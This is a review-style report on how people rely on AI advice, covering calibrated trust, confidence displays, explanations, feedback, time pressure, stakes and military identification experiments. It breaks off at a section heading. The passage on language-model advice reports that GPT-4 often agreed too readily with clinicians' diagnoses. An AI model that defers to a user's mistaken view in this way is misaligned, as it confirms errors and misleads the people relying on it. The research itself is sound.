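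In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) link both following bad advice and rejecting good advice to trust. They define trust as a person's attitude that a system or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted the navigation system too much and did not step in when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, in contrast, had too little trust in automated controllers and rejected ones that could have helped them.

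Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two properties: resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or moments instead of the whole system. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly in 96% of daytime images and 60% of night images, and analysts see equal numbers of each. An analyst who expects it to be right 78% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little by day and too much at night. With separate expectations for day and night, the analyst would know when to override it.

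### When trust and reliance come apart

Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and intention shapes behaviour. Lee and See point out that other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied a system's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

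People can also differ in how much they use an aid without differing in how much they say they trust it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ, so a developer who asked only about trust would have missed the change in use.

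In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up answers, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily because social factors made it easier to turn to than a human expert. A person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI either, according to earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust*.

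Some studies find a strong link between stated trust and behaviour, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes. But the link is too unreliable for an organisation to judge a system by a trust survey. The organisation has to count how often users follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

### Displaying the AI's confidence

A confidence score should help users follow the AI when its confidence is high and think for themselves when it is low. Users can then follow more good advice and reject more bad advice, provided that the AI's mistakes are concentrated among its low-confidence answers.

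Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with online workers on three tasks. In one, people judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. The AI alone was right on 84% of the reviews and people alone on 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right on 89%, which is synergy. Teams also beat both the AI alone and people alone at judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

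A simple rule could produce a gain of this size if people followed the AI only where it was most confident. The AI made one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. Someone who followed it on the first 25 and worked alone on the rest, with the usual accuracy of 82%, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 right, or 89%. Participants may not have used this rule, and they may also find the reviews where the AI was less confident harder.

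The set-up favoured the participants. The AI's raw confidence scores did not match its accuracy, so the researchers corrected them using other reviews. Participants also earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so they could not earn it by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time. Every assisted group saw the confidence score, so the experiment cannot separate the score's contribution to the gain from the recommendation's. Raees and Papangelis include displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

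### Explaining the advice

An explanation could raise the switch rate by showing people why the AI is right, and the hold rate by exposing bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation. One highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. A third showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. They also tested explanations prepared by a human expert.

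None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people with highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%, compared with 89% without them. On that task and the law school questions, such explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes obvious and then learned to rely on the AI less.

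Explanations had looked better in earlier research because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people alone predicted income categories correctly 65% of the time, the AI 75% and the team 73%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even an explanation that doesn't help them spot its mistakes.

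Users may prefer explanations even when they don't improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert's explanations, with the opposing side added when the AI was unsure, found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups were about equally accurate.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and shows that some explanations do reduce over-reliance. The idea is that people weigh costs against benefits. In simple terms, checking is worthwhile when:

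chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > effort of checking

An explanation helps if it makes the advice easier to check or the check more likely to succeed. The heatmaps at the Siemens factory directed inspectors to the suspect component, whereas a user shown highlighted words in a review still has to read the whole text. Raees and Papangelis similarly report that deductive explanations, which apply general rules to the case, improved appropriate reliance, while lists of influential features and comparisons with similar examples had no effect.

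### Making people answer first or pause

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI, which they then apply. A cognitive forcing function interrupts this habit, for example by making users answer before they see the advice or wait for it to appear. This interruption should raise the hold rate, because people who have worked out an answer have a reason to defend it. It could also lower the switch rate if they become attached to a wrong answer.

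*To Trust or to Think* found that forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, so users given a choice may reject the design that helps them most. The paper also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so forcing functions may be least helpful to the users who most need prompting.

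Later evidence for cognitive forcing functions is weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions on people checking an AI's writing plans and drafts for errors. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people doubted sound work, and few differed in how often people missed real errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis did no better than those who saw it first.

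Answering first may also affect the measurements. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed it. If answering first makes people more resistant to wrong advice, those experiments overstate how often people reject wrong advice when they see it at the same time as the case.

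### Training people on the system's failures

Training should teach people to recognise the kinds of case the AI gets wrong. In the invented example from the first section, the human and the AI disagree in 28 of 100 cases, with the AI right in 18 and the human in 10. Suppose partly hidden vehicles account for 7 of the 10 cases in which only the human is right, and 3 of the 18 in which only the AI is right. An analyst who overrides the AI on partly hidden vehicles and follows it on the others has a switch rate of 83% and a hold rate of 70%. The team scores 92%, compared with 88% for the AI alone.

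A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is much less useful. If it leads the analyst to reject half of all contrary advice, right or wrong, the team scores 84%. Raees and Papangelis found that a poor first impression of the AI reduced appropriate reliance, so training that opens with dramatic failures could make people reject good advice.

There is little direct evidence that teaching people an AI's specific weaknesses helps. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a dynamic control task. The physicians who had taken a general 20-hour course about AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think training may help explain why West Point cadets judged algorithmic advice better than the public did, but they cannot prove it.

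### Telling people whether they were right

Outcome feedback tells people the correct answer after each case. This should let them learn when the AI is more accurate than they are, and so follow more good advice and reject more bad advice. Berger and colleagues looked for this effect by re-analysing all 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis.

Two researchers independently coded each study's design, and a colleague settled their disagreements. They recorded whether participants got feedback, practice trials or payment for good performance; how many cases they judged and over how many sessions; and whether they saw the AI's advice before or after answering. Ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. In 94 of those 98, participants got feedback after every case. Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy (the team's performance compared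 with that of the better partner alone) with and without feedback and explanations.

| Condition | Effect sizes | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

For all studies together, the estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval of −0.01 to 0.69. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The data were 2.36 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't (a ratio called the Bayes factor), which is weak evidence that it matters.

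Among studies with explanations, the advantage of feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21, which is strong evidence of an effect. Among studies without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no effect. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. However, the interval for explanations with feedback still includes zero, so even teams with both may not have beaten the better partner.

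These are comparisons between studies, and none of the studies varied only feedback, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy more likely. For example, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the ten feedback studies, supplied 36 effect sizes from its three tasks, more than any other study. The researchers deliberately chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which leaves more room for synergy with or without feedback. All participants got feedback, but those who also saw explanations did no better than those who saw only confidence scores.

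Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such differences by adding to their model, one at a time, the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. The effects were in the same direction in all 12 versions. This is reassuring, but these checks can't account for unrecorded features or for several features acting together.

The true benefit of feedback could also be larger than these estimates, because most studies report one average for the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three data sets that recorded every case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

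Only an experiment that randomly assigns feedback and explanations can settle this question. The feedback would have to resemble what people get at work, because learning is much harder when feedback arrives late or is often wrong.

### Why reliable systems make rare failures harder to catch

As an AI improves, each check is less likely to find anything. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches any mistake. If the AI is wrong once in ten cases, a person finds one mistake per 200 seconds of checking, on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000, finding one takes more than five and a half hours. People who stop checking may be responding reasonably to the odds, even if the rare mistake would be disastrous.

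Parasuraman and Riley write that how well people monitor automation depends partly on its reliability and consistency, people's workload, and how visibly the system displays its state. For example, *How Can I Trust You?* explains that drivers who trust a car that can steer and watch the road are likely to leave the system on and monitor the driving less.

Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, report that studies consistently found more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. An aid that sometimes performs badly gives people a reason to keep checking and examples of its mistakes. The aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy, so the comparison does not show which matters, though Kahn and colleagues take the finding to suggest that higher accuracy increases automation bias.

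A team can miss a larger share of its AI's mistakes and still be safer overall. Suppose people catch 60% of the mistakes of an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, but only 20% of the mistakes of an AI that is wrong in 1%. The first team lets mistakes through in 4% of cases and the second in 0.8%. But human review prevents mistakes in 6% of cases on the first team and only 0.2% on the second, so an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch the last few errors may get little protection from them.

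Feedback can't easily fix this, because people get few chances to learn from rare failures. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a person has to see nearly 700 to have an even chance of seeing a mistake. One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases, so that people practise finding them and the organisation can measure how many they miss.

### Advice from language models

Language models write equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers, so users can learn little about the quality of the advice from how well it is written. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised people's trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This fits the cost-benefit account, since a link lets users check something other than the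 AI's own words.

Conversation with an AI can change many people's minds. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants approved or rejected an expert's opinion, talked with an AI and then decided again. Between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection, regardless of how warm the AI's tone was or how much it tailored its answers. Participants who knew more about AI relied on it more, so general knowledge of AI does not necessarily make people sceptical. These figures measure the AI's influence, and they would be just as high if the expert had been right.

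A language model may also agree with its user too readily, as GPT-4 often did in the Everett trial after seeing the clinicians' diagnoses. If the AI repeats a user's mistake, no disagreement prompts the user to reconsider, and a higher switch rate cannot help. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Having the model answer before it sees the user's view prevents it from deferring to that view.

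Confident wording can also mislead people. Bansal and colleagues could correct their AI's numerical scores by comparing them with its past accuracy, but a model that writes "definitely" gives users no score to correct. Lee and See cite earlier research in which a computer that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while hesitant phrasing appealed to submissive ones. Wording can therefore affect how readily people accept advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

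### Which interventions improve both rates?

The table shows the most likely effect of each intervention, based on the experiments above and the reasoning behind it. Few of the experiments reported both rates directly.

| Intervention | Switch rate | Hold rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores that match accuracy | Up | Up | Synergy on three tasks, but no group without scores |
| Explanations that only argue for the AI's answer | Up | Down | Two of three tasks in Bansal and colleagues |
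| Explanations or sources that make checking easy | Up | Up | Factory heatmaps and clickable sources |
| Answering first or pausing | Uncertain | Up | Less over-reliance in one experiment, little effect in another |
| General warnings about mistakes | Down | Up | Indirect, from poor first impressions |
| Training on specific weaknesses | Up | Up | One control task |
| Feedback combined with explanations | Up | Up | Correlation between studies |

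Raising the switch rate can still be worthwhile even if it lowers the hold rate. In the invented example, only the AI is right in 18% of cases and only the human in 10%. Raising the switch rate by ten points adds 1.8 points to the team's accuracy, and lowering the hold rate by ten points subtracts 1.0. A persuasive explanation that did both would make this team more accurate even if it taught nobody to recognise a mistake. The trade stops being worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

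## What do time pressure and high stakes change?

Time pressure often makes people accept more of an AI's mistakes. It also lowers the accuracy of people working without AI, sometimes much more than that of people working with it, so AI can help more when time is short. Raising the stakes has made people think longer without making them more accurate, but the stakes in those experiments were small sums of money and imaginary patients.

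### What a deadline could do to reliance

A person who is short of time may accept the AI's answer without checking it, or ignore the AI because reading its advice takes time. The cautious user from the first section and the AI together score 87%. If a deadline makes this user accept both right and wrong contrary advice 20 percentage points more often, the score rises to 88.6%, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If the user accepts both 20 points less often, the score falls to 85.4%. Both figures assume that hurrying doesn't make the user's first answers worse, but it probably would.

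Researchers disagree about which response is more common. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as well established that time pressure increases reliance. It proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools and tests it on 40 people building web applications, half with one hour and half with four. It argues that a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed, which fits the experiments better.

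### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for working out which medicines would work. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The less effective medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone scored 70%.

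Each puzzle had a 60-second countdown that turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others answered before seeing it and then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 participants to work for 20 minutes with or without the clock. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own answers.

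| | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure increased over-reliance when the advice came with the puzzle (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and marginally significant.

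The AI nevertheless helped more under time pressure. Without time pressure, people who saw the advice with the puzzle scored 11 points higher than people without AI. With it, they scored 23 points higher, because time pressure lowered their scores by only three points but lowered the scores of people without AI by 15. Time pressure can therefore increase both automation bias and augmentation. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups without AI were about half as large as the others.

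Some of the over-reliance may also have been sensible for people in a hurry, because a second-best medicine still cured the alien and reduced the score by only half a point. An operator who accepts a wrong identification has no such partial success.

In a separate experiment with 159 participants, Swaroop and colleagues turned time pressure on and off every five minutes. When advice was shown with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed. This made the two conditions harder to compare, but it also suggests that habits formed under pressure can carry over to work where there is time to check.

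### When the advice arrives

Advice that comes with a case can save work, because people can accept it instead of thinking the case through, but advice that comes after they have answered adds work. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks to vary the time people had before giving a first answer and the time they had afterwards to weigh the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to keep their own answers when they had less time to weigh the suggestion. The effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task.

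Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as a case where people relied less on automation when time was short. In two experiments, participants screened luggage X-rays, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each one. The shorter limit hurt performance both with and without the aid when the aid gave its advice before the inspection, but only without the aid when the advice came afterward. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

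In other experiments, a deadline helped when the aid was very reliable. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under pressure followed it and did as well as the aid or better.

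The likely reason is that a deadline leaves less time to override the aid, and frequent overrides hurt performance when the aid is very accurate. The luggage results show that people do not always do better under pressure, even with a highly reliable aid.

People may also use software more often without changing how they approach the problem. In a simulation where participants matched missiles to missions, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that participants called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies.

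These experiments suggest that people in a hurry choose the quicker response, which is to accept advice that comes with the case and to keep their own answer when advice comes later. The luggage experiments don't fully fit this pattern. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and only the alien experiment randomly assigned both the deadline and when the advice came.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

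Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals instead of online workers. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The countdown raised the error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had AI. This is the same pattern as in the alien experiment, but here the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.46). The pathologists moved about 48% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 54% of the way with it (p = 0.017).

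Average errors were smaller with AI, but decisions were not better. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so in practice it often matters most whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. Among the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 moved from the correct side to the wrong side after wrong advice, while only 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side after right advice. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since the same expert can judge an image differently two weeks later.

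Of the 38 cases, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these errors worse but not more frequent, because the estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

These counts also leave out cases where the AI repeats a mistake the expert has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) calls this false confirmation and suggests it may increase when time is short.

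### Why different people need different help

Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied on the AI. The half who over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under time pressure. The other half did better than people without AI under time pressure, but not better than the AI alone.

This comparison is partly circular, because people who reject an AI's mistakes will tend to score well. So the researchers also sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the second ten. The result largely held, so over-reliance seems to be a fairly stable habit, at least within one session.

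The two groups also benefited from getting the advice at different times. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. Software could therefore make habitual over-reliers answer first on hard cases and give everyone else the advice immediately.

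Swaroop and colleagues did not test software that adapts in this way, and their analysis was exploratory. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would over-rely, so the software would have to identify those people from their decisions on cases with known answers. Showing advice only some of the time can also increase over-reliance. Without time pressure, participants over-relied more on advice shown with the puzzle when it appeared on only some puzzles than when it appeared on all.

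### Paying people to be careful

Researchers often raise the stakes by changing what participants earn. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. For some reviews, workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

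The threat of losing money made workers spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. But workers in two of the three groups accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. The hold rate fell by about 6% among those who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. It did not fall among those who saw highlighted words. Overall accuracy barely changed.

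The 30-second limit did more harm. Workers took about 20 seconds on average, so they hurried more than they needed to. Among those with ChatGPT explanations, both the switch rate and the hold rate fell significantly. Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, but that alone would have raised the switch rate. Because both rates fell, workers must have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. A written explanation takes time to read and judge, which may be why the deadline did the most harm in this group. The individual rates are rough because each worker saw only four wrong recommendations in each condition.

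### Imagined consequences

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, combined a larger bonus with a more serious story. The 52 online participants diagnosed a bone disease in invented creatures made of blocks, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 X-rays. The disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50 in the low-stakes group, compared with a life-threatening disease and a £4.50 bonus in the raised-stakes group.

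The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had AI, but they were no more accurate and went along with more of the AI's mistakes. Their median hold rate was 33%, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054). Their switch rate was 67%, compared with 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Johnson concludes that under raised stakes, people who took longer relied more on wrong advice. The paper's estimates support a weaker conclusion. The effect of raised stakes almost exactly cancels the benefit of extra time, so taking longer seems to have neither helped nor harmed.

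The second group also probably didn't feel that much more was at stake. In both groups, the median rating for the importance of their diagnoses was 5 out of 5. The second group needed 90% accuracy to secure the full bonus, while the low-stakes group needed 75%. An AI that was right 70% of the time could not get anyone to 90%, so the difficulty of the target may have affected people as much as the story did.

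### Responsibility for harm

People may behave differently when they will have to answer for a death than when they could lose a small amount of money. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to an AI because doing so spreads the responsibility. People who expect to have to justify the decision themselves could equally reject the AI.

The nearest evidence is a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, which Haduong and Smith describe. It found that the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made the managers' reliance less appropriate. The managers had real responsibilities, but the researchers asked how they would behave rather than observing their decisions.

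People may also object to using algorithms for some kinds of choice. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment by Castelo and colleagues in which algorithm aversion was stronger for subjective tasks, such as predicting the results of speed dating, than for objective ones, such as predicting financial outcomes. People may also resist algorithms when choosing whose life to put at risk, since that involves judgements on which people disagree, but a study of speed dating is weak evidence for this. Haduong and Smith point out that even experiments on serious subjects such as loan defaults had little tangible effect on the people making the judgements.

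### Stress and fatigue

A countdown on a screen produces little of the fear or exhaustion of a real emergency. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which stress from time pressure narrowed people's attention and reduced their vigilance and working memory, so they used less of the available information. An operator in that state would probably notice fewer signs that an AI was wrong. Experience may offer some protection. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the job relied less on the AI, and Haduong and Smith note that expertise can reduce the effects of stress. Results from online workers may therefore exaggerate how strongly trained operators would respond to time pressure.

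Researchers have studied tiredness less than deadlines. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, observed that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to how the effects of automation depend on the operator's condition. This matters for any staff working through the night, because tired people may need more help from automation while being less able to check its output.

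Aviation simulators offer realistic tasks but not necessarily real pressure. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) tested how well people spotted aircraft on conflicting paths in an air traffic control task. People with a decision aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The experiment varied the aid's reliability but not the operators' stress.

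Time pressure in hospitals is real, but it differs from a laboratory deadline. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a deadline. The stroke trial described earlier involved real emergencies, but its result measures speed, not how well the teams handled false alerts or noticed missing ones.

None of these studies measured how people treat an AI's mistakes when they have seconds to decide and a wrong decision could kill someone. The luggage screeners had 4.5 seconds, but no passengers depended on their answers. The stroke trial involved real patients but did not test how teams responded to wrong advice. Researchers could not ethically plant AI errors in life-or-death decisions, so evidence on this combination of conditions has to come from simulations or records of real operations.

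## How do people respond to AI advice in military experiments?

Military personnel in recent experiments gave AI advice less weight than much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Israeli personnel were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people than when it came from software. In Australia, labels made to look like an AI's had no clear effect on whether trainee officers fired. It is harder to tell whether AI improved their decisions, because most of these experiments measured how much people followed advice, not how accurate they were with it.

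### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they judged ten more images, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each.

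After most of these answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They randomised all of this, including whether the recommendation was right, so about half the advice was wrong regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

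Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in training, participants followed the AI more often than the human, perhaps because they expected a half-trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst. They also changed their answers more often on the harder images, where they had less information to rely on.

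The paper's main claim is that people's knowledge of AI affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on an index that combined experience of AI, familiarity with it and factual knowledge about it. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer on an AI's advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

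This analysis counts a changed answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows how much people followed the AI but does not establish how well they chose. The people at the peak may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. The top of the index also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 got both knowledge questions entirely right. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice images correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing would do well to follow any adviser who is right more than half the time.

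### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. They recruited the cadets through a required course in international relations, whose director offered a small amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

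The analysis of accuracy covers only advice from the AI, and only the easier images, on which participants could check every feature for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer when its advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
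| Counted as algorithm aversion, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row is the more useful measure of automation bias, because correct advice cannot cause this kind of error. Its figures adjust for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

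Even the fourth row understates how often people gave up a right answer, because it includes trials in which the participant started with the same wrong answer as the AI. Excluding those trials would raise both rates, probably the civilians' more, since they seem to have made more mistakes of their own.

The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the differences between conditions are safer to use than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not help the cadets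 here because both versions were wrong equally often.

Neither group distinguished much between the AI and the human analyst. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have been wary of advice in general. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cadets stick to their own judgement than that they understand the specific weaknesses of AI.

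### Were nearly half the cadets' decisions averse to AI?

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at 44% to 45% of trials compared with 4% to 9%. But the aversion figure probably includes many people who had the right answer from the start, so it may not mean that an army's main problem would be getting soldiers to take its software's advice.

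According to its text, the paper analyses only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. The 236 cadets judged five easier images each, for a total of 1,180 trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. About 524 trials should therefore have included AI advice of any kind, and the paper analyses 516. For the civilians, the expected number is 1,560 and the paper's total is 1,592. Because the advice was right half the time, only about half of these trials should have involved a disagreement.

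Kahn and colleagues' measure of aversion to AI may count some agreement as rejection. They count participants as following the AI if they changed their answer to match its advice, and as rejecting it if they did not. A cadet might correctly identify an enemy aircraft, receive matching advice from the AI and confirm the answer. If the total includes such trials, that cadet counts as averse to the AI because the answer did not change.

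Many of the 229 cases that the paper counts as aversion may be trials in which the cadet already had the right answer. For a rough estimate, suppose the AI's advice was right in 258 of the 516 trials. The cadets then changed a wrong answer to the right one in the other 29 trials. If their first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials. That leaves about 30 trials, or 6% of the total, in which a cadet rejected correct advice.

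| Cadets' first answers right | Real rejections of correct advice | Switch rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77%, as in practice | about 30 | 49% | 90% |
| 60%, if hurrying made them less accurate | about 74 | 28% | 87% |

On either assumption, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so the cadets accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the same calculation gives an implausible result for the civilians. A starting accuracy of 52% would mean they accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, though they may have done better on the test images than during practice. The full counts of first answers would settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, the 44% should not be used as an estimate of how often soldiers refuse good advice.

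This problem does not affect the finding on automation bias, because the 20 cadets' errors and 143 civilians' errors were all changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Is it the training?

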